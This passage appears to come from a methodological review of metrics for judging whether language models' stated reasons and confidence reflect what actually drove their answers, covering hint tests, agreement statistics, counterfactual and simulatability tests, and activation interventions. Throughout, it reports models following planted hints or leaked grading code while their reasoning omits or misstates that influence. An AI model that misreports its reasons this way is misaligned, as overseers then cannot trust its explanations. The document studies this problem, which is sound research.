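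Checking whether a model says its answer depended on the hint is a better test of whether its stated reasons are accurate than checking whether it mentions the hint. In Young's data, every answer moved to a wrong option that the hint named, so a model that mentions the hint but claims to have reached that option independently has probably misdescribed the hint's role. A mention can also mean very little, because open reasoning models usually begin by restating the prompt and regularly mention the hint as they do so, as *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* observes. But a mention may be enough for someone who only needs to know that the prompt contains a suspicious hint.

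Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, use a different standard. They gave 15 models information about a user's preferences and counted only reasoning that stated a decision to tailor the answer to those preferences. Two judge models scored every transcript using the same instructions. One judge gave higher rates for all 15 models, but their rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.846. A shared criterion may therefore make rankings more stable, but it doesn't make the rates comparable between judges.

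Some transcripts are hard to classify under any criterion. In one from the Redwood replication, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that C was correct, noted several times that B was the expected answer in leaked grading code, and then answered B. Claude Opus 4.8 classified the answer as dependent on the code, while Claude 3 Opus classified it as independent because DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included arguments against using the code.

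A study must also specify which text the classifier reads. In *Lie to Me*, Young searched for hint-related keywords and found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Many newer commercial models show only a summary of their reasoning, so their rates are not directly comparable with rates from full transcripts.

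### Cohen's kappa

Two classifiers can agree often simply because both usually say "yes". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if each classifier kept its own rate of "yes" labels but assigned them independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

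For sycophancy hints, the pipeline and the Sonnet judge both labeled 1,095 cases "yes" and 54 cases "no". The pipeline alone labeled 883 cases "yes", and the judge alone labeled 2 "yes". Observed agreement is (1,095 + 54)/2,034, or 56.5%. The pipeline labeled 97.2% of cases "yes" and the judge 53.9%, so chance agreement is 0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461, or 53.7%. Kappa is (0.565 − 0.537)/(1 − 0.537) = 0.06.

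The pipeline also answers "yes" in almost every case where the judge does, although the low kappa makes the two classifiers look as if they have almost nothing in common. With such different rates of "yes", the highest possible kappa is only 0.064. The low score therefore reflects a difference in strictness and gives little evidence of random disagreement about individual transcripts.

### Base rates and alternatives to kappa

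The table covers all five hint types. The last two columns, calculated from Young's counts, are alternatives to kappa.

| Hint | Pipeline "yes" | Judge "yes" | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 97.2% | 53.9% | 56.5% | 53.7% | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% | 50.9% | 44.6% | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 54.1% | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
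| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 80.8% | 67.0% | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Unethical | 88.4% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 72.5% | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The classifiers agree more often on unethical hints than on grader hints, but kappa is lower for unethical hints. Both classifiers output "yes" more often on those hints, which raises chance agreement from 67.0% to 72.5% and leaves less room for agreement above chance.

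This sensitivity to base rates is the main objection to kappa. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two annotators agreed on 97% of responses, but kappa was only 0.60 because one of the two labels applied to only about 5% of them. In *AVCORP* (2026), kappa was 0 despite 99.5% agreement. Kappa is always 0 when only one rater gives every item the same label, however often the other rater agrees. If both raters give every item that same label, kappa is undefined.

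PABAK (prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa) fixes chance agreement at 50%, so it equals twice the observed agreement minus 1. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but sets chance agreement to 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two rates of "yes". Chance agreement then falls as the labels become more one-sided, instead of rising as it does in kappa. Unethical hints again rank ahead of grader hints under both measures.

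But these alternatives can hide failure on a rare label. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) reports an AC1 of 0.997 and a kappa of 0.74 for the same labels, most of which recorded that neither annotator had selected an item. If 5% of transcripts don't mention the hint and a judge misses all of them, the judge agrees with a perfect annotator 95% of the time. AC1 would be about 0.95 and kappa would be 0. The low kappa is the more useful warning when those transcripts matter most.

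The choice of agreement measure matters less when the labels are fairly balanced. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) compared a judge with a human annotator on 100 items, of which the human labelled 38 as silent. Kappa and AC1 were both 0.94. A study should report the four counts behind its agreement score, since readers can calculate any of these measures from them.

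McNemar's test checks only whether one classifier labels more cases "yes" than the other on the same set. It uses only the cases where the two disagree. The statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), where b is the number of cases that only the first classifier labels "yes" and c is the number that only the second does. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. The statistic is 881²/885 = 877 for sycophancy hints and 83²/543 = 12.7 for grader hints.

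The statistic can be low even when the classifiers often disagree. If each had said "yes" alone in 300 cases, it would be zero despite 600 disagreements. For grader hints, the classifiers' overall rates differ by only 2.9 points, but they disagree on 19% of the transcripts. The test also treats cases as independent, although each of Young's questions could appear up to 60 times, once for each combination of model and hint. This can make a difference look more certain than it is. Gema and colleagues avoid this problem in their intervals by resampling whole scenarios instead of single transcripts.

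### Does silence mean that the reasoning was unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that leaving out the hint may make the reasoning incomplete without making it false, because a short text cannot list everything that affected an answer. They tested three small models with hints from a professor, from metadata, and from black squares that marked an option. In every setting, the reasoning left out the hint in at least 80% of the cases where a model switched its answer.

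They first checked whether the silent reasoning still affected the answer by replacing it with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. The reasoning therefore sometimes affected the answer, but that doesn't make it accurate, because a misleading argument can also affect an answer.

In their second test, Zaman and Srivastava drew 128 samples per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k switched answers acknowledged the hint. With professor hints, this chance reached almost 90% for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16. They take the increase as evidence that single samples are incomplete. But the chance rises with k whenever acknowledgement is possible, and a model that acknowledges the hint in 13% of samples would reach 89% at k = 16. They reply that the chance barely rose with k for metadata hints and black squares, which they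 would not expect if acknowledgement were random. However, it would also barely rise if the model almost never acknowledged those hints, and a user normally reads only one sample.

The strongest evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the hint's direct effect from its effect through the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava kept the question without the hint, but replaced the model's original reasoning with reasoning that it had written under the hint and that didn't mention the hint. With professor hints, this made the hinted answer significantly more likely for every small model and dataset. The hint had therefore changed the answer by changing the reasoning, so the reasoning was not merely a rationalization of an answer the model had already chosen. But someone reading it would still not learn that the argument began with the professor's suggestion, and the acknowledgement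 rate measures this omission.

The study's judge was also weak. It agreed with the researchers' labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If these figures describe the same sample, about 16% of the transcripts acknowledged the hint, so labelling every transcript "silent" would have matched the researchers 84% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first test using only transcripts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

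## Stated reasons: correlation and prediction tests

A model can get a perfect acknowledgement rate by mentioning every hint, whether or not it affected the answer. Other tests avoid this by also counting how often the model mentions hints that had no influence.

Suppose a researcher adds a cue to 1,000 questions, and it changes the model's answer to 100 of them. The table shows four ways the model's explanations might mention the cue.

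| Mentions in 100 influenced answers | Mentions in 900 other answers | Acknowledgement rate | Phi | Highest possible phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 540 | 60% | 0 | 0.27 |
| 60 | 45 | 60% | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| 90 | 315 | 90% | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 900 | 100% | undefined | – |

The acknowledgement rate is 60% in both rows. In the first row, the model mentions the cue equally often whether or not it influenced the answer, so a mention doesn't help the reader identify influenced answers. In the second row, 57% of the explanations that mention the cue (60 of 105) belong to influenced answers, although only 10% of all answers were influenced.

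### The phi coefficient

The phi coefficient is Pearson's r for two yes-or-no variables, here whether the cue changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it:

phi = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Among influenced answers, a is the number that mention the cue and b is the number that don't. Among the other answers, c is the number that mention the cue and d is the number that don't. For the second row, phi is (60 × 855 − 40 × 45)/√(100 × 900 × 105 × 895), or 0.54.

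Phi can reach 1 only if the number of explanations that mention the cue equals the number of answers the cue changed. Cohen's kappa has a similar limit. With 600 mentions, as in the first row, phi could not exceed 0.27 even if the model mentioned the cue in all 100 influenced answers, because the other 500 mentions would misleadingly accompany answers the cue did not change. In the last row, phi is undefined because the explanations never vary, and a study should score that model as zero.

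### Counterfactual tests

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) developed this approach in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, using inserted words instead of hints. They fine-tuned small T5 models to give an answer and an explanation, then searched for words that changed the answer when added to the question. If the new explanation contained none of the added words, they counted it as unfaithful. In one example, the model compared a caption about a man in a black suit with the sentence "A tall person in a suit". Adding "blue" before "suit" changed the answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", but the new explanation was "A man is not a tall person".

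The original counterfactual test, with random and learned insertions combined, found a failure for up to 37% of the questions in one dataset and up to 59% in another. These percentages depend on how many insertions the researchers try per question, since trying more can expose more failures. Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading these percentages as overall rates of unfaithfulness.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a model could pass the test every time by copying the whole question into its explanation. The test also treats influence as all or nothing. An insertion that raises an option's probability from 49% to 51% may change the answer and count as influential, but one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not count.

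Their correlational counterfactual test (CCT) addresses both problems. It is the Pearson correlation, over all insertions, between whether the explanation mentions the added word and how much the word shifted the model's answer probabilities. The shift is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability across the answer options. With two options, the shift is 0.02 in the first case above and 0.48 in the second.

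Switching to CCT changed the order of the datasets for Llama 2 70B when it answered first and explained afterwards:

| Dataset | Influential words missing from explanation | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA (commonsense questions) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| e-SNLI (relations between two sentences) | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ComVE (which sentence defies common sense) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA scores best on the original test and worst on CCT. The ECQA explanations often repeated large parts of the question, so they usually mentioned the added word whether or not it mattered.

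### Verbosity, rare effects and scale

CCT needs answer probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed phi-CCT, the phi coefficient between whether the answer changed and whether the model mentioned the added word. Across their models, datasets and prompts, phi-CCT explained 92% of the variance in CCT, while the original test explained 9%.

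They also made the argument about gaming precise by working out the highest score a model can get when its mentions are statistically independent of the words' influence. Such a model can get a perfect score on the original test, but its expected score on CCT and phi-CCT is at most zero.

The study covered 75 models from 13 families, most of them open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs, kept the 5% of insertions that a language model rated most natural, and tested 20,000 insertions per dataset. They also prompted the instruction-tuned models for explanations of different lengths.

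Qwen2.5 72B scored higher on CCT and phi-CCT when told to be concise than when told to be comprehensive. The second and third rows of the first table show how this can happen, if we suppose they describe one model under the concise and comprehensive instructions respectively. The comprehensive explanations mention the cue 30 percentage points more often for both influenced and uninfluenced answers, which raises the acknowledgement rate from 60% to 90% but lowers phi from 0.54 to 0.34. Phi falls because uninfluenced answers are nine times as common as influenced ones, so most of the extra mentions are false alarms.

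Phi therefore depends on how often the insertions change the answer. Suppose explanations mention 60% of the insertions that change the answer and 5% of those that don't. Phi is then 0.59 if half the insertions change the answer, 0.54 if a tenth do, and 0.28 if 1.4% do. The actual share for Qwen2.5 72B on ComVE is 1.4%. A difference in phi between two datasets may reflect the insertions rather than the explanations.

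Siegel and colleagues (2025) propose F-AUROC to remove this dependence. For each length instruction, they plot the mention rate for influential words against the rate for other words, then calculate the area under the outer edge of the points. The second and third rows each give 0.775 on their own, and a model that could produce both kinds of explanation would get 0.86. A model that mentions influential words and other words at the same rate should score 0.5. But chance can only raise this score, because the method ignores points below the diagonal, so small samples will inflate the scores of weak models.

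Larger models did better on F-AUROC within each family, and every metric rose with task accuracy. This doesn't show that larger models have better access to their own reasons, because the most plausible reason for an answer to a commonsense question is often the real one. The model mentioned "exultantly" when it changed an answer about whether a teacher wanted her class to enjoy a field trip, as a person would, but left out "greyish" when it changed an answer about whether a man was outdoors. A model that simply gives plausible reasons can get a positive phi if plausible words also tend to be the influential ones.

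Single-word insertions can also make a word look unimportant when the question already contains another sufficient reason for the same answer. Text matching misses synonyms and counts "this detail is irrelevant" as a mention. Changing whole concepts is more realistic, but *Walk the Talk?* (2025) notes that a model may still infer a person's race from their name after the researcher deletes the race, and that replacing the value is less prone to this problem.

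### Simulatability gain

Another approach tests whether reading an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions, as it should if the explanation describes how the model makes decisions. The researcher doesn't have to decide what counts as a mention. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this test counterfactual simulation, as opposed to forward simulation, in which the reader predicts the answer that the explanation accompanies. An unfaithful explanation can pass forward simulation more easily, because the text may reveal the answer.

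Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the improvement as a share of what was possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 points and the normalized gain is 30%. Very different gains can have the same normalized value. A rise from 95% to 96% and one from 60% to 68% both give 20%, so readers need the two accuracies as well.

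The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no decisions from seven datasets. In one dataset, the model judged from a short description whether a patient had heart disease. The related question described another real patient who differed in at most two features, such as age or type of chest pain. Five other language models then predicted the model's answer to the related question, first without the explanation and then with it. The study used 7,000 pairs of questions.

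Explanations improved predictions for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. The normalized gain varied widely between datasets, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. A predictor that knew each model's most likely answer would have reached a normalized gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations achieved 35.6% and 34.9%.

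Mayne and colleagues also tested whether any sensible explanation would help as much. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer:

| Family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another family's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
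| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The difference was statistically significant in all five families, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But 88% to 95% of the gain remained when the explanation came from another model, so most of it came from reasoning that several models share.

### Why the result is more favourable than hint tests

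Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests stop being informative as models improve, because the tests depend on a weakness that newer models show less often. That is a good reason to want another test, but it doesn't explain why the two kinds of test give such different impressions.

Hint tests and the simulatability study measure different things. A hint test checks whether the model discloses one particular influence, often one that would look bad. In the simulatability study, the influences were mostly ordinary reasons such as age or blood pressure, which a model has little reason to leave out. An incomplete explanation can also be useful. Suppose a model follows a professor's hint about one patient but justifies its answer by the patient's age. If age does affect the model's other diagnoses, the explanation will help a reader predict them, even though it conceals the hint.

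The standard for success is also lower, because any average improvement in prediction counts in the model's favour. Even the best explanations removed only about a third of the predictors' errors. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which would kill the four men.

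Results from hint tests may not carry over to other behavior in either direction. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, cite a training method that improved faithfulness by 35 points in a hint setting but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. They built a system that finds unexpected behavior in real conversations and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30. Cases like this let simulatability tests cover a wider range of causes than planted hints or tables of patient data do.

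### Comparing with other models' statements

Exchanging explanations is one form of a more general control for self-knowledge, which tests whether a model's statement about itself predicts its behavior better than other models' statements do. Blandfort and Pawar applied this control to statements about future behavior. They used nine behavioral tests and nine models, and ran three of the models both with and without reasoning. One test measured, for each exam subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The model had to predict these rates, and its score was the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across subjects.

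| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| Same description, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Its own measured record on other conditions | 0.19 |
| Same record, read by Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| Same questions, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Same questions, other models' predictions about themselves | 0.35 |
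| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Asking about the model itself never improved the average. The 0.35 for other models benefits from averaging several models' predictions, which cancels some of their individual errors. A fairer comparison scores each model's predictions against every model's behavior. Those predictions correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behavior and 0.25 with the other models' behavior.

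The rule that constant predictions score zero matters here because models often denied any bad behavior. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted from a description that it would never give up a correct answer in any subject, so it scored zero on that test.

Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the analysis with Spearman instead of Pearson correlation. No method's average changed by more than 0.05, and the main conclusions held. They say that the order of the methods was preserved, but one close pair switched. Predicting rates from the exact questions scored higher than choosing between pairs of those questions on Pearson (0.24 to 0.22) but lower on Spearman (0.23 to 0.25). Results on single tests changed more. On a test of breaking airline policy, which had only seven conditions, the correlation for predictions from the exact questions fell from 0.11 to −0.05.

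Neither coefficient detects a general tendency to understate. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A study of self-reports should therefore report the average signed error alongside the correlation.

These findings conflict less with the simulatability study than they seem to. In both, most of the useful information was not specific to the model, and explaining an answer just given is easier than predicting a rate across many situations. The small advantage of a model's own explanations also has another possible cause. In a development analysis by Blandfort and Pawar, models predicted the exam accuracy of other, named models. These predictions correlated at 0.28 with the predictor's own accuracy and only 0.21 with the accuracy of the model it was asked about. Working through a question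 seems to affect a model's predictions about any model, so its account of a decision may fit its own behavior even if the model is not reporting on itself. Related results did not replicate on held-out data, so this remains only a possibility.

### Intervening on activations

If a cue changes a model's answer and the explanation omits the cue, the text can't show whether the model used information about the cue while writing the explanation. The model may have constructed a rationale from the answer alone, or the cue may have influenced the explanation without being mentioned. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires a test of the model's internals.

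Reading activations has not yet helped with the related task of predicting behavior. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and asked whether a proposed edit to the prompt would change the behavior. Three tools that describe activations in words or as lists of features did not improve Claude's predictions for either of the two models studied. The descriptions often included both the cause and the behavior, but one tool's descriptions gave a causal link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

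Changing activations is a more direct test. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer to an exam question would change if a hint were removed. The training labels described the model's behavior before training, and an added penalty kept its answers close to the original ones, but some still changed. When the old and new behavior called for different explanations and the model's explanation matched one of them, it matched the new behavior 79% of the time.

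They then copied activations from one question into another, one layer and token position at a time, and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 across positions. In a model trained without the penalty, whose explanations fitted its old behavior better than its new one, the correlation was 0.527. The second figure is a useful baseline because the answer and the explanation both depend on the same question, so some correlation is likely even without faithful self-report.

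*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how much such baselines matter. Telling three models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option made them choose it 64 to 68 percentage points more often. In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of explanations credited the expert. Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations that represented which option the expert had named, and changed the activations along it while the model explained its answer.

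In the most promising case, the direction recovered the named option almost perfectly, and changing it affected the explanation stage more than changing a random direction with similar geometry did. But changing a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which option the expert had named, so the result failed the test. A fourth model passed on one measure, although the edits being compared differed in size. These failures don't show that the cue had no influence on the explanations, since the model could have used it in a way the test did not cover.

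The size of an edit also affects what a positive result means. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) found that effective steering vectors in two models were 77 and 26 times as large as the median natural change in activations. Edits of natural size had little effect. An explanation that changes only under such large edits may not depend on that activation in normal use. Studies should therefore report the size of their edits relative to natural variation, as well as the effect of a scrambled-label control.

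## When metrics disagree, and how to choose

Zhang and colleagues applied three kinds of confidence metric to the same answers, so their study shows how much a conclusion can depend on the metric. They tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Sixteen were base models, trained only to predict text, and 14 were instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow requests. Eight of the ten tasks were classification, from judging grammar to answering exam questions, with at most 200 questions each. For these, the internal signal was the model's probability for the option it chose. The other two tasks, CoQA (questions about a passage) and TriviaQA, had open-ended answers, so the internal signal was semantic entropy over five samples.

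### Averages and single answers

For the classification tasks, the researchers averaged stated confidence and token confidence for each combination of model, task and prompt. Across combinations, these averages had a correlation of 0.48. Across individual answers within each combination, the correlation averaged only 0.135, and a correlation of that size accounts for less than 2% of the variance.

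The higher figure mostly reflects a difference between base and instruction-tuned models. Instruction-tuned models had higher stated confidence and higher token confidence, so combining the two groups produces a positive correlation. Within each group, the correlation of averages was 0.26 for base models and −0.005 for instruction-tuned models.

Stated confidence and token confidence can correlate highly across single answers even when many of those answers are wrong. In one task, the models had to pick the humorous misspelling of a film or band name. They often picked wrongly, yet their stated confidence followed their token confidence unusually well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both scores may have reflected how familiar the spelling looked.

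### Did instruction tuning improve agreement?

The answer depends on the metric:

| Metric | Base | Instruction-tuned | p | Did agreement improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation across single answers | 0.118 | 0.172 | 0.054 | Perhaps |
| Distance from token confidence | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.044 | No |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 | <0.001 | No |

The first two p-values fall on either side of 0.05, but the evidence for the two opposite answers is about equally strong. Only the difference in ECE is clear, but ECE compares stated confidence with correctness. The token confidence of the instruction-tuned models had an ECE of 0.286, compared with 0.13 to 0.14 for the base models. An instruction-tuned model that reported its token confidence perfectly would therefore have about the same high ECE, so the difference is not evidence that tuning made the statements less faithful.

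On the open-ended tasks, correlation provides stronger evidence that instruction tuning improves agreement. On each task, the instruction-tuned model had the higher correlation in nine of ten Llama and Mistral pairs. The average correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.40 on TriviaQA and from −0.03 to 0.08 on CoQA. These tasks have no matching distance figure.

In the classification tasks, the base and instruction-tuned models also received different prompts. The base models saw two worked examples with middling confidence scores, while the instruction-tuned models got their instructions in a system prompt.

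Comparing successive versions of a model gives equally mixed results. An asterisk marks a change with p below 0.05.

| Update | Correlation | Distance | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 0.057 → 0.126* | 0.272 → 0.281 | 0.197 → 0.234 |
| Mistral 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.125 → 0.116 | 0.291 → 0.261 | 0.258 → 0.204* |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 0.340 → 0.218* | 0.175 → 0.205* | 0.144 → 0.151 |

A researcher who used only correlation would conclude that the Llama update helped and the Mistral update did nothing. One who used only ECE would conclude that the Mistral update helped and the Llama update may have done harm. The comparison between families depends less on the choice of metric, since Qwen was significantly better than Llama on all three.

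### Why spread helps one metric and hurts another

Zhang and colleagues then used regression on 363 settings to find which features were associated with better agreement. The 28 predictors included accuracy, model size, task, and the mean and spread of each confidence score. With the other predictors held fixed, settings whose stated confidence was one standard deviation more spread out had a correlation 0.19 standard deviations higher. But their distance was also 0.78 standard deviations higher, and cross-channel ECE was 0.32 higher.

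Some of this is arithmetic. If stated confidence has standard deviation s, the internal signal has standard deviation t and their correlation is r, then

mean squared gap = (difference of means)² + s² + t² − 2rst.

The gap grows with s, the spread of stated confidence, once s exceeds r × t, the correlation times the spread of the internal signal. At a correlation of 0.135, the threshold is 13.5% of the internal signal's spread. When a model's statements carry little information, the gap is therefore smallest if stated confidence hardly varies, but that also leaves little order to detect.

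The regression can't show that making a model vary its numbers more would improve their order. For example, adding random noise to every number it states would increase the spread and lower the correlation. The 363 settings also share models and tasks, so they are not independent. Several predictors are calculated from the same scores as the outcomes.

The prompt experiments in the study are closer to a causal test, although each prompt may change several things at once. Opening the prompt with criticism, praise or an irrelevant sentence raised average stated confidence from 8.43 to between 8.61 and 8.81 out of 10. It also lowered the correlation between stated and token confidence from 0.27 to between 0.13 and 0.18. Asking the models to make their numbers reflect their output probabilities did not significantly change either figure.

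### Similar reversals in other studies

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared three signals from Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions. The models answered 28% of the questions correctly. The researchers recalibrated each signal separately for each pairing of model and question set. The last row adds a constant speaker for comparison.

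| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |
| Always 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.202 |

Of the three real signals, stated confidence has the best ECE and the worst Brier score, while sampling has the worst ECE and the best Brier score. The constant has a better ECE than all three.

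The contrast between calibration and AUROC is sharper when accuracy is near the ceiling. In *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, one model's stated confidence had a lower ECE than its internal signal (0.011 against 0.053) but also a much lower AUROC on the same predictions (0.56 against 0.95). *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) found AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.92 for two signals whose calibration plots looked the same. That model was 99% accurate on clear images, so those AUROCs were computed from few wrong answers and need wide confidence intervals.

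The best signal can also change during a conversation. In *Not One Belief* (2026), stated confidence initially had an AUROC of 0.56, while three other signals were near 0.85. After a turn meant to persuade the model, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.73 and that of answer likelihood fell to 0.63.

Xia and colleagues compared how different metrics ranked the same combinations of model and confidence estimator. ECE and the Brier score both measure confidence against correctness, but their rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.64. Ignoring ties, this means they disagree about which of two combinations is better in about 18% of comparisons. AUROC and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.26, so they disagree in about 37%.

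### The running example on every metric

The same reversals appear among speakers A, B and C. A always states 0.30 less than its internal confidence, B always states 0.95, and C always states 0.60.

| Metric | Compared with | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | Internal signal | 1.00 | undefined | undefined | A |
| AUROC | Correctness | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 | A |
| AUARC, steps | Correctness | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.60 | A |
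| Brier score | Correctness | 0.169 | 0.363 | 0.240 | A |
| MFG | Internal signal | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.72 | B |
| Cross-channel ECE | Internal signal | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.22 | B |
| ECE, five bins | Correctness | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.00 | C |
| cMFG | Internal signal | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.80 | C |
| cMFG* | Internal signal | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.80 | C |

A is the only speaker whose numbers carry information about individual answers, yet it scores best on fewer than half of these metrics. Its error is constant and so easy to correct, whereas the numbers from B and C contain no ordering to recover. When two metrics conflict, it therefore makes sense to check whether the reported numbers rank the answers in the same order as the internal signal before checking how closely the values match.

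### Start from the claim

Researchers disagree about which metric should be the default. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider calibration more useful than ranking for deployment and want every benchmark result to include a calibration score. *Bigger or Cheaper?* recommends AUROC as the primary metric because ECE hid the difference between the paper's signals. Each recommendation suits a different use, so researchers should write down the claim they want to make before choosing a metric.

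| Claim | Metrics to report | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| The confidence can sort answers or decide which to withhold | AUROC and a stepwise rejection curve | ECE |
| "70%" means right 70% of the time | ECE and the Brier score with its three parts | AUROC |
| The statement reports an internal state | Rank correlation across single answers, a value-based measure, a conditional measure and controls | Any comparison with correctness |
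| The stated reasons credit what changed the answer | All four counts of influence and mention, with phi | Acknowledgement rate |

**Sorting and withholding.** A single operating point is often easier to understand than AUROC or a whole rejection curve. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) reports the share of answers that a system can handle automatically while staying above a target accuracy. In the running example, D states 0.80 for the first four answers and 0.95 for the rest. A and D can both keep six answers at an 80% target, but at a 90% target A can keep three and D none.

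If one confident mistake could do serious harm, ECE and the area under a risk-coverage curve may not be enough, because neither captures rare, extremely overconfident errors (*BAS*, 2026). Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, penalizes these errors much more than the Brier score does. For a wrong answer, raising confidence from 0.99 to 0.999999 raises the Brier penalty only from 0.98 to 1.00, but triples the log loss, from 4.6 to 13.8.

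Where possible, a study should also test the intended use directly. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano answer each question 16 times, then chose the final answer by vote. Accuracy was 73.1% with equal votes, 75.3% with votes weighted by three confidence phrases, and 78.3% with weights from 0 to 10. The equal votes came from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, so the different prompt may explain part of the gain.

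Reading a model's stated confidence as a probability requires the Brier score, because a model can get a low ECE, as C does, by always stating its overall success rate.

The claim that a model is reporting an internal state needs the most evidence, because a model that always gives the same answer can do well on both value-based and conditional measures. The rank correlation must be computed from single answers within one task. The controls depend on the rival explanation. Partial correlation controls for question difficulty, and other models' statements control for general knowledge. If the internal signal is a probe, probes for other concepts serve as controls.

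Experiments that alter a model's internal state need sham trials, in which the researchers change nothing. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) asked models whether anyone had altered their computation. Qwen2.5-7B answered that nothing had changed on all 94 altered trials and all 96 sham trials, so its answers were right about half the time but didn't distinguish the two kinds of trial. Its stated confidence in those answers did distinguish them weakly, with an AUROC of 0.647. Researchers who scored only the yes-or-no answers would have missed this signal.

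**Judging stated reasons.** Siegel and colleagues showed that a model can pass a mention test by repeating the whole question, so the metric must also count the answers that were not influenced. A hint study should also report how often the model follows hints and who or what judged whether an explanation credits a hint.

### What to report in every case

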